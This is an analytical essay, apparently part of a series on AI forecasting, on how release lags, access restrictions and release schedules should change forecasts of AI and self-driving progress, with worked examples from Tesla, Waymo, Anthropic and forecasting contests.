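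$$T = \tau\,\frac{\ln R}{\ln g}$$

The highway figures give a $g$ of 8.5 per half-year. At that rate, a further thousandfold gain, or three more nines, would take 3.2 half-years. The table compares this with slower rates, including the rate for city driving, where the same website's figures rose only from 21 to 40 miles.

| Assumed pace | Doubling time | One more nine | Three more nines |
|---|---|---|---|
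| Highway figures | 1.9 months | 6.4 months | 1.6 years |
| Doubling every six months | 6 months | 20 months | 5.0 years |
| City figures | 6.5 months | 21 months | 5.4 years |

The highway data are too weak to support the fast estimate. Drivers who choose to report aren't a random sample, and they may disagree about which interventions were critical. The newest version also ran only on cars with Tesla's newer computer. Most importantly, the older figure included builds from before Tesla switched its highway driving to a neural network at the end of September 2024. Hetzner notes that the improvement looks much more linear when counted from after the switch. Much of the eightfold gain may therefore have come from a single rewrite, which Tesla couldn't repeat every six months.

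Two figures are also not enough to show that the pace is constant. Engineers can find common failures quickly, but rare ones take longer to find and test. If the first tenfold gain takes 6.4 months and each of the next two takes twice as long as the one before, the thousandfold gain takes almost four years. Measurement also slows down as interventions become rarer. At 85 miles per intervention, 8,500 miles of driving produce about 100 interventions to study, but at 724,000 miles per intervention, the same number takes about 72 million miles.

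Counting from January 2025, the fast estimate ends in August 2026. That month, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that Tesla's Austin robotaxis appeared to be operating fully autonomously. This doesn't confirm the estimate, because the estimate used highway miles and Tesla's taxis mostly avoid highways. A company can go driverless sooner by choosing easier roads instead of waiting for its system to become more reliable.

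### Musk's forecasts and their outcomes

| Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | A million robotaxis in 2020 | About a dozen monitored cars in June 2025 |
| July 2020 | FSD functionality complete by the end of 2020 | A beta for selected owners, who had to supervise it |
| August 2020 | Limited release of the rewrite in 6 to 10 weeks | Released on 20 October 2020 |
| By January 2025 | Unsupervised FSD in Texas in 2025 | Robotaxis in Austin from June, with safety monitors |
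| July 2025 | Robotaxis for half the US population by the end of 2025, if regulators approved | Service only in Austin and, with supervision, the San Francisco Bay Area |
| July 2025 | Unsupervised driving in owners' own cars, in some areas, by the end of 2025 | Tesla now aims for the second quarter of 2027 |

These are not all of Musk's forecasts, and journalists are more likely to recall the ones that failed. But the one that came true was about giving software to a few people who would supervise it, while the others all depended on reliability, permission or scale as well.

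The forecast about half the population mixed three milestones. *Tesla sells off after Elon Musk scraps his 2025 sales growth target* (Hetzner, 2025) quotes Musk as saying Tesla would "technically be able to do it", assuming regulators approved. If the forecast failed, Tesla's supporters could blame the regulators. But in Austin, it was up to Tesla when to remove the monitors, and investors were waiting for a date. Its cars had driven 7,000 miles in their first month there, and a monitor had recently had to stop one from crossing a railway line as a train approached.

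Tesla had reported 14 robotaxi crashes in Austin by February 2026, about eight months after the launch, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Fortune (2026) calculated a rate of about one crash per 57,000 miles. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) put the human average, including unreported minor crashes, at about one per 200,000 miles, so the robotaxis crashed roughly 3.5 times as often. But several of their crashes were minor, including a collision with an animal and one in which a car backed into something at 6 mph (Carscoops, 2026).

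Tesla said its robotaxis drove over 380,000 miles without a safety monitor between 22 January and 22 July 2026, with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). That distance was too short to prove much about safety. Human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in the areas where Waymo operates, according to *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (El Español, 2026). At that rate, human drivers would have a 24% chance of driving 380,000 miles without an injury crash.

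The later evidence is stronger. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) reports 3.1 million driverless miles by 18 October, still without an injury. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance. If that is right, they would have had only about a one in 9,000 chance of causing none. But Tesla produced both the count and the estimate, and it also chose the roads. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* notes that the driverless cars stay at low speeds and off highways, so it remains unclear how safely they would drive on highways. The federal road safety agency is also looking into reports that robotaxis broke the speed limit near schools.

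Tesla's driverless mileage increased eightfold between late July and mid-October. Mileage depends on the number of cars and their hours as well as on the software, and once Tesla trusted its cars to drive alone, it could add many more without improving the software further. Anyone who judged the software by its mileage would have seen a sudden leap in the summer of 2026.

Tesla has kept expanding since. By 12 November its robotaxis were running around the clock in eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). A week later, Tesla opened rides in the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel, to the public in Dallas. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) reports that Texas has registered 1,507 Tesla vehicles and 1,321 Waymo vehicles for driverless operation, but cautions that a registered car isn't necessarily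 carrying passengers. Tesla's service is now real but far smaller than Musk expected. In 2025 he promised two million driverless cars by 2026, according to ClubAlfa's *Tesla, la guida (davvero) autonoma slitta al 2027* (2026).

People who bought FSD for their own cars are still waiting to use it unsupervised. In October 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said that this might be possible in the second quarter of 2027. According to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026), their cars could drive unsupervised only as part of Tesla's robotaxi network and within its zones. Cars with the older HW3 computer won't be able to. Musk may be more optimistic. According to a headline in Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026), he claims that owners' cars could join the fleet "next month". Tesla also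 plans to deliver the first Cybercabs to private buyers in December, so those buyers might get an unsupervised car before people who paid for FSD years ago.

### Waymo's path

According to EVXL, Waymo spent a decade documenting more than 13 million test miles in California before it received its commercial driverless permit there. Tesla has logged 562 test miles in the state since 2016.

After this long preparation, Waymo grew from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, and from a few markets to 15, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver. People who first heard of Waymo in 2024 saw a tenfold increase in about two years but missed the decade of testing that made it possible.

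Reliability that is good enough for a small fleet may not be good enough for a large one. Waymo drives about 50 million miles a quarter. At the rate of Tesla's first months, one crash per 57,000 miles, it would have almost 900 crashes a quarter, while Tesla's original dozen cars could go for months without one. Waymo's actual rate is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the rate for human drivers, but that still amounts to about 33 a quarter. To grow tenfold without more injury crashes, Waymo would have to cut its rate to a tenth of what it is now.

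Higher mileage also doesn't mean the service is proportionally more useful. Hubbard reports that Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger.

### Different permissions in different places

Tesla's robotaxis drive alone in Austin but need a safety driver in San Francisco, even though the cars are no worse there. California asks for data on any system above Level 2, the level at which a human driver must supervise, and ClubAlfa says that Tesla prefers not to provide it. So permission to deploy can depend on what a company is willing to disclose as well as on what its cars can do.

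The levels of driving automation describe who is responsible. Tesla's *Article 39*, its safety case for European approval, explains that FSD (Supervised) is a Level 2 system because Tesla designed it for a driver who watches the road, whatever the software might be capable of. Owners have driven more than 6.5 billion miles with it, roughly 2,000 times the distance Tesla's cars had driven without supervision by October 2026. The supervised miles provide a lot of training data, but they are weaker evidence of how the car would do alone, because an attentive driver prevents some crashes. Tesla also admits that its fleet data don't control for traffic, weather or time of day, and drivers may turn FSD on mainly when driving is easy.

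In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority became the first in Europe to approve the supervised version, five and a half years after American testers received theirs.

Regulators can also withdraw permission. Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025. In May 2026 it paused freeway service because its cars had problems with construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles. Freeway service resumed in July. On 11 November California barred Waymo from all the state's freeways, after three of its cars entered an active construction zone and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that the company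 also paused freeway rides in its other markets.

Waymo's average safety record was excellent throughout. But a weakness in one rare situation can go unnoticed in an average over hundreds of millions of miles, and regulators may care more about that weakness than about the average. A forecaster who declared driverless freeway travel solved in November 2025 would have had to retract the claim six months later.

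### One language model, several releases

Language models are easier to deploy than cars in some ways. Customers can check a model's answer before acting on it, so the model can be useful even if it is less reliable. A developer can also serve new customers as soon as it has enough chips, without building vehicles or preparing a new city. Permission can be a bigger obstacle, however, because greater ability may delay a model's release. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview largely because it was so good at hacking, whereas Tesla's cars had to wait because they weren't good enough to drive alone.

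Developers have responded by splitting releases. When OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2, it mainly decided when people would get the model. In 2026 developers also decided which of a model's abilities each group of customers could use.

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, then used one underlying model for both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with different safeguards. Fable 5 passes certain risky requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, which had been available to customers since May. So in June, programmers who asked Fable 5 for ordinary software got a new model, while anyone who asked it for a working attack got the old one, if the safeguards worked. The release therefore improved the best AI coding ability available to the public, but may not have improved the best hacking ability.

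OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra, which it launched in September with its strongest cyber functions restricted. A benchmark table lists one release date for Astra, but customers who wanted those functions had to wait longer.

Access can also end, as it did with Waymo's freeway rides. Three days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic announced that it was suspending both Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

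### When was it deployed?

The answer depends on who is asking. The table gives the date on which different people could first use a system.

| Person | System | First use |
|---|---|---|
| Selected Tesla owner who supervises the car | FSD beta | 20 October 2020 |
| Passenger in Austin, with a monitor in the car | Tesla robotaxi | June 2025 |
| Passenger in Austin, without a monitor | Tesla robotaxi | 22 January 2026 at the earliest |
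| Passenger in San Francisco, without a safety driver | Tesla robotaxi | Not by mid-November 2026 |
| Anthropic employee | Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 |
| Selected early customer | Mythos Preview | By 26 March 2026 |
| Member of the public with a coding task | Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 |
| Member of the public with a request that the safeguards divert | Fable 5 | Not on that date |

Tesla spent most of the years between 2020 and 2026 making a better system. It rewrote and retrained its software several times, so its passengers in Austin weren't using a delayed copy of the 2020 beta. The table's Mythos dates all fall within about fifteen weeks and concern models of the same class, so decisions about access account for much more of that delay.

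People also need different dates for different purposes. A regulator who worries about what a model might do inside the company should count from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff began to use Mythos Preview. An economist who studies the effect on software jobs would probably start with 9 June. Neither date is right for a bank that wants to know when criminals might have such a model, because Fable 5's safeguards were meant to keep its most dangerous abilities from them.

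## How should a forecast allow for the gap?

Two people can agree about when a company will build a system and still give very different dates, because one means when the first version works and the other means when an ordinary customer can first use it. A forecaster should therefore decide which event to forecast before correcting for any lag.

### Choosing the event

A forecast could be about when a system first exists inside a company, is announced, becomes available to customers, or comes into wide use. Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts, uses the announcement in *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), which asks when such a system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". The prediction market Manifold has a copy of the question, under the same title, that gives the full rules. The system must pass a two-hour conversation test with judges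 who try to identify it as a machine, assemble a complicated model car, and do well on exams and programming problems.

A confident and credible statement that an existing system meets the criteria is enough, even if the developer doesn't demonstrate the system or let anybody use it. The official date is the day a talk, paper, press release or other public report first described the system and its abilities. A slightly older question about "weakly general" AI, reproduced in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), has easier tests, including a school maths exam and an old Atari game, but uses the same rule about dates.

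If Claude Mythos Preview had met all the criteria, the question would have resolved as 7 April 2026, the day the model was announced. A forecaster who correctly predicted when Anthropic's staff would first use the model would have been six weeks too early, and one who correctly predicted the general release of Fable 5 would have been nine weeks too late. Some people might even have argued for 26 March, when the press reported the leak.

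The rule also applies retroactively, so if a paper describes a system in March and the judges decide in September that it qualifies, the date is March. Anyone still forecasting in June would have been predicting something that had already happened in public.

Other forecasters choose an event inside the company. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, predicts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) defines this as an AI so valuable that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. No company is likely to face that choice, so outsiders would have to infer the date from other evidence, perhaps long afterwards.

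A question about release should also specify who must have access. AI Futures Notes doesn't count access for a limited number of partners as public deployment, and adds that even internal access may be restricted to one part of a company. A question about wide use should set a threshold, such as a million paying customers or driverless rides in ten cities, because making a system reliable and getting permission to use it can delay wide use by years.

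### The MATH contest

A forecast's deadline can affect its outcome as much as the choice of event. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group opened a forecasting contest on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of difficult school-level maths problems that the group had made. The group recruited forecasters through a platform that pays for accuracy, and asked them to predict the best score on 30 June of each of the next four years. The best MATH score at the start was 6.9%, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022.

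The actual result was 50.3%, from Google's model Minerva. According to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), it came out on 30 June, the day the forecasts resolved. Steinhardt was told that this was a coincidence. If Google had published a day later, the forecasts for 2022 would have looked much better and the surprise would have counted against the forecasts for 2023, even though Minerva would have been just as good at maths. Google's researchers must have had the result before they published it, so a question about the best score anywhere, published or not, would have had the same answer on 29 June.

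Anyone who writes such a question can make it less sensitive to luck by asking when the best published score will first pass 50%. A one-day delay then changes the answer by one day rather than by tens of percentage points.

### Counting the lag once

Most data on AI progress carry public dates. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) plots time horizons against release dates, and Epoch charts its index in the same way. A trend fitted to these dates already contains the release lag. If the best score on release days follows the line

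$$P(t) = a + r\,t$$

and developers always take $L$ months from freeze to release, then the internal frontier follows the same line, shifted earlier by the lag:

$$I(t) = P(t + L) = a + r\,(t + L)$$

Suppose the public line reaches some level on 1 January 2028 and the lag is three months. The forecast is then 1 January 2028 for the public frontier and 1 October 2027 for the internal frontier. The January date already allows for testing, because the models that produced the trend had also gone through testing before they got their dates. It's easy to count the lag twice by assuming that the company will finish building the system in January and release it to customers in April.

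More generally, the correction is the time between the event that dated the data and the event in the question.

| Dates in the data | Event in the question | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | None |
| Release | Existence of an internal version | Earlier by the release lag |
| Announcement | Release | Later by the wait after the announcement |
| Freeze | Release | Later by the release lag |

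The third row matters because data sets differ in what they count as a release. Kwa and colleagues dated models by announcement, and METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, a month before the general public could use a model of that class. Epoch lists publication and release dates in separate columns, so users can choose the date that suits their question.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published by the AI Futures Project, makes the correction in the second row. It forecasts when the leading company will have a "superhuman coder" internally, meaning an AI system that the company could run as 30 agents for every research engineer it has, with each agent doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Lifland and Jurkovic extrapolated METR's results for public models, then subtracted the gap between internal and public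 models from the date they got. Treating the corrected date as a release date would be the opposite mistake, because the public would get such a system later, if at all.

### When the lag is changing

The shift is this simple only if the lag stays constant. Lifland and Jurkovic originally argued that the lag had been shrinking, and that this was a reason to expect progress to accelerate. They cited a rumour that OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after pretraining ended, while xAI released Grok 3 after one month.

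A computational physicist who writes as titotal objected in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) that the effect is the reverse, because a shrinking lag makes public progress look faster than the underlying progress. GPT-4 and Grok 3 came out 23 months apart, but their pretraining ended 29 months apart. If the index rises by 15 points a year when measured by release dates, it rises by only 11.9 points a year when measured by the dates pretraining ended. Extrapolating the public trend for two more years gives a gain of 30 points, but if the lag stays at one month, customers will get about 24. Lifland and Jurkovic have since added a note saying that their argument was mistaken.

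The example doesn't measure the true pace, because it compares two different companies. Titotal also notes that GPT-4 probably improved during those seven months, so the end of pretraining is a poor substitute for the freeze date. A lag that shrinks at a steady rate changes the slope of the trend but doesn't make it curve upwards. The trend would falsely appear to accelerate only if the lag started shrinking recently or began to shrink faster.

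### Estimating today's internal frontier

A nowcast of the best internal version needs an estimate of the lag, and a single number would hide how uncertain it is. Suppose a forecaster gives lags of two, four and seven months probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. These are assumed values, though the known cases suggest a similar range. The mean lag is

$$0.5 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 7 = 3.6 \text{ months}$$

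At 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month, the internal version is on average 4.5 points ahead on the day of a release. The gap then grows by 1.25 points a month until the next release.

| Lag | Chance | Gap on release day | Two months later | Four months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 50% | 2.5 points | 5 points | 7.5 points |
| 4 months | 30% | 5 points | 7.5 points | 10 points |
| 7 months | 20% | 8.75 points | 11.25 points | 13.75 points |
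| Mean | | 4.5 points | 7 points | 9.5 points |

People tend to allow for the lag but forget the time since the last release, which accounts for more than half of the average gap by the fourth month.

The spread matters most when a question is about a threshold. Suppose we want to know whether, on release day, a company already has a version 6 points better than the one it is releasing. There is a 20% chance that it does, even though the mean gap is only 4.5 points, because a lag of seven months would be enough. The chance that it has a version 4 points better is only 50%, even though 4 points is less than the mean gap.

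Lifland and Jurkovic also use a spread, putting the gap between internal and public models at the arrival of the superhuman coder at 1.2 months, with an 80% chance that it lies between about a week and six months. The long upper tail raises the mean to about 2.6 months. Even this looks low to me if it is meant to describe a typical day rather than the day of a release. If a company releases a model every four months, its public version has been out for two months on average, and any delay before release adds to the gap.

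The table assumes that the company didn't pause its training, and it leaves out models that a company never intends to sell, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

Testing adds a further delay. METR runs about 1,000 attempts to evaluate a model, which takes at least one to two weeks, and it sometimes has to fix broken tasks and start again. It added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart 15 days after release, but took more than two months to add Gemini 3 Pro. METR plots each model at its release date, so the delay doesn't bias the trend line, but it does leave the newest part of the chart incomplete. A nowcast should therefore count from the release date of the last model tested, and a quiet period on the chart is only weak evidence of slow progress. Lifland and Jurkovic expected their curve for one benchmark to be slightly too fast, partly because METR had reported no new record in the first quarter of 2025,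 but a record could have gone unmeasured.

In a spring 2026 nowcast, a commenter on LessWrong's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* put the time horizon at 80% success at a bit over an hour for the best public models and guessed a bit under two hours for the best internal ones. If those figures mean 65 and 110 minutes, the internal models were about three quarters of a doubling ahead. That is five months of progress if the horizon doubles every 207 days, or three and a half if it doubles every four and a half months. The guess is close to the table's figure for a release one or two months old, or for release day at the faster rate. It is only one person's guess, though, and the commenter warned that the time-horizon measure increasingly depends on rather unusual tasks.

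### Adding the release calendar

A trend line suggests that the public frontier improves a little every day, but a company's customers get its improvements only when it releases a new version. Suppose a company releases a version every four months and freezes each one three months before release. Its internal version improves by 1.25 points a month, and it has just made a release.

| Release | Freeze | Points above the last release |
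|---|---|---|
| Month 4 | Month 1 | 5 |
| Month 8 | Month 5 | 10 |
| Month 12 | Month 9 | 15 |

Customers get a version 9.5 points better than the current one in month 8. They have to wait until month 12 for one that is 10.5 points better. The developer's own engineers pass these two levels in months 4.6 and 5.4, less than four weeks apart. For a threshold $X$ points above the last release and a release interval $\Delta$, the two dates are

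$$T_{\text{public}} = \Delta \left\lceil \frac{X}{r\,\Delta} \right\rceil \qquad\qquad T_{\text{internal}} = \frac{X}{r} - L$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of releases. A straight line through the release points would have given months 7.6 and 8.4. It is almost right for the first threshold and more than three and a half months too early for the second. If we don't know where a threshold falls between two releases, we should expect the public to reach it about half a release interval after the line does.

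A small change in the pace has the same effect. At 14 points a year instead of 15, the version released in month 8 would be 9.3 points better rather than 10. It would miss the threshold of 9.5, and customers would have to wait until month 12.

In such a case, nobody knows the pace or the scores precisely enough to choose confidently between month 8 and month 12. If the forecast for the month 8 version has a standard error of 3 points, that version has a 57% chance of reaching the lower threshold and a 43% chance of reaching the higher one, so a four-month jump in the predicted date becomes a difference of 14 percentage points in probability. Because of the release schedule, months 9, 10 and 11 should still get very little probability, apart from the chance that a release comes early or late. If the question has a deadline, it matters a great deal whether it falls at the end of month 11 or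 the end of month 12.

Release schedules matter less for a forecast of the best public model from any company. A new model takes the lead about every seven weeks, so rounding up to the next release adds only three or four weeks on average. The schedule matters more for a threshold that only one company is close to reaching.

### Updating on a new release

When the next version comes out, a forecaster can easily make the mistake of dividing its gain by the time since the previous release and extrapolating. In the example, if the month 4 version is 7.5 points better than the last one instead of the expected 5, dividing by four months gives 22.5 points a year, which is 50% faster than the forecaster thought.

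The forecaster should first compare the score with the forecast for its freeze date. If the company rushed this version and froze it in month 3, it contains six months of work, and 7.5 points is exactly what the old pace would produce. In that case, the forecaster should shorten the estimated lag and keep the pace unchanged. The shorter lag also lowers the nowcast, because less unseen work has accumulated since the freeze.

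If the freeze date really was month 1, the extra 2.5 points need another explanation. They may come from measurement error, a one-off advance or a faster pace. A standard way to combine the old estimate of the pace, $r_0$, with the newly observed one is

$$r_{\text{new}} = r_0 + w\,(r_{\text{obs}} - r_0), \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_{\text{obs}}^2}$$

where each $\sigma$ is the uncertainty of that estimate. Let the forecaster believe that the pace is 15 points a year, give or take 3. An error of 3 points in the gain becomes an error of 9 points a year when the gain took only a third of a year. The weight $w$ is then 0.1, and the new estimate is 15.75 points a year rather than 22.5. The next four months of work should bring 5.25 points, not another 7.5.

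If the extra points reflect a real one-off advance, the starting level and all later forecasts should move up by 2.5 points, while the pace stays the same.

The title of the LessWrong post *Over eight months of progress in two* describes Mythos Preview's jump on Anthropic's index. The next Mythos model gained only about as much as the old trend predicted. People tempted to extrapolate from the jump would have expected more than four years of progress in the following year.

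On the other hand, forecasters who ignore a large jump can do worse than those who overreact a little. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems on which the previous record was 2%. At the time, people were predicting the best score for the end of 2025 in an AI Digest survey. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was about 30% too low before the o3 result and about 10% too high after it.

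Epoch's analysis describes a larger error by its own author, who expected in May 2025 that the score would be clearly above 50% by the end of the year. It was 40.7%. Part of the problem was the starting point of 25%, which came from OpenAI's own tests before release. Epoch's highest measurement for o3 was 18.7%. Comparing a developer's early result with an outsider's later one can make the jump look larger and the progress after it look smaller.

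### How forecasters have done

The AI Digest survey had 421 participants, mostly people early in their AI careers who expected rapid progress. The table compares some of their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
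| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

On the whole, these benchmark forecasts are good. Participants could also give ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Between 70% and 87% of the ranges for benchmarks did contain it, which is close to the intended 80%, but only 58% of the ranges for revenue did.

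Release timing explains little of the benchmark errors. On Cybench, some participants seem to have allowed too much for secrecy. They expected companies to withhold high scores on a hacking test to avoid scrutiny, but the companies published them. Epoch thinks others failed to extrapolate the existing trend. On SWE-bench Verified, some participants started from 55% because the survey didn't yet include o3's score of 71.7%. That outdated starting point should have made their forecasts too low, but the median forecast was too high.

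Late data also affected the results themselves. Epoch first gave the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. The correction doubled the forecasters' apparent error. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro, and Epoch thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if anyone had tested them, so the RE-Bench forecast that looked nearly perfect may have been too low.

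Revenue is the clearest case of a timing error. The starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true figure at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure. With the same growth, the correct figure would have given a forecast of $21.8 billion, so the old data caused about two fifths of the error. The rest came from revenue growing faster than almost anyone expected.

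The forecasters in the MATH contest badly underestimated progress, although timing determined which year's forecasts failed. Their point forecast didn't pass 50% until 2025. Steinhardt also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety to predict the 2026 score, and they gave only about a 25% chance that it would be above 50.3%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for which he mentions no last-minute result, the forecast was 57% and the actual score was 68%, also outside the forecasters' range. The experts Steinhardt spoke to did no better. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he includes himself among those who underestimated progress.

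Nobody can fully score the AI Digest survey for 2026 until the year ends, but Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast from April 2025 allows a rough earlier check. They started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success, and their central estimate of the doubling time was four and a half months. Without any further acceleration, this gives about 1 hour 50 minutes after 13 months, in April 2026. The public models had reached a bit over an hour, so the forecast was about three months too early for the public frontier. It would have been almost exactly right for the internal frontier if the guess in the LessWrong comment was correct, but they had fitted their trend to public models, so the fair comparison is with the public figure. METR has also changed its set of tasks since then, which makes an error of three months hard to distinguish from no error.

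### When the lag is too small to matter

For forecasts of distant events, a gap of a few months hardly matters, because nobody knows how fast AI will improve over the next decade. The Metaculus question on general AI had a median of July 2032 when 1,741 people had made forecasts, and the middle half of the combined forecast ran from November 2027 to December 2041. A shift of 3.6 months is small compared with that 14-year range.

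The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also shifted by much more than the correction for the gap. Lifland and Jurkovic subtract a median of 1.2 months for the internal gap. In May 2025 Lifland changed how one of their models treats diminishing returns to research, and this alone moved its median by 13 months. They later found that a programming error in the other model had shifted its median by about nine months. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months, partly because of new METR data. Work on the trend would therefore improve these forecasts more than work on the lag.

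We can estimate where the balance changes. If the pace is uncertain by a fraction $s$, the date of an event $T$ months away is uncertain by roughly $sT$ months. The lag is at least as large as this when

$$T \le \frac{L}{s}$$

If the lag is 3.6 months and the pace is 15 points a year, give or take 3, then $s$ is 0.2 and the limit is 18 months. For an event ten years away, the uncertainty about the trend is 24 months, nearly seven times the lag. For an event six months away, it is only 1.2 months, so ignoring the lag would cause a larger error than misjudging the trend.

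A nowcast is the extreme case, because $T$ is zero. Uncertainty about the future trend doesn't matter, and the estimate depends on the lag, the time since the last release and the recent pace. The same lag hides more progress when the pace is faster, as Buck and Anders also note, so a lag that is negligible in a forecast for 2035 made today could matter a great deal to someone estimating the internal frontier in 2035.
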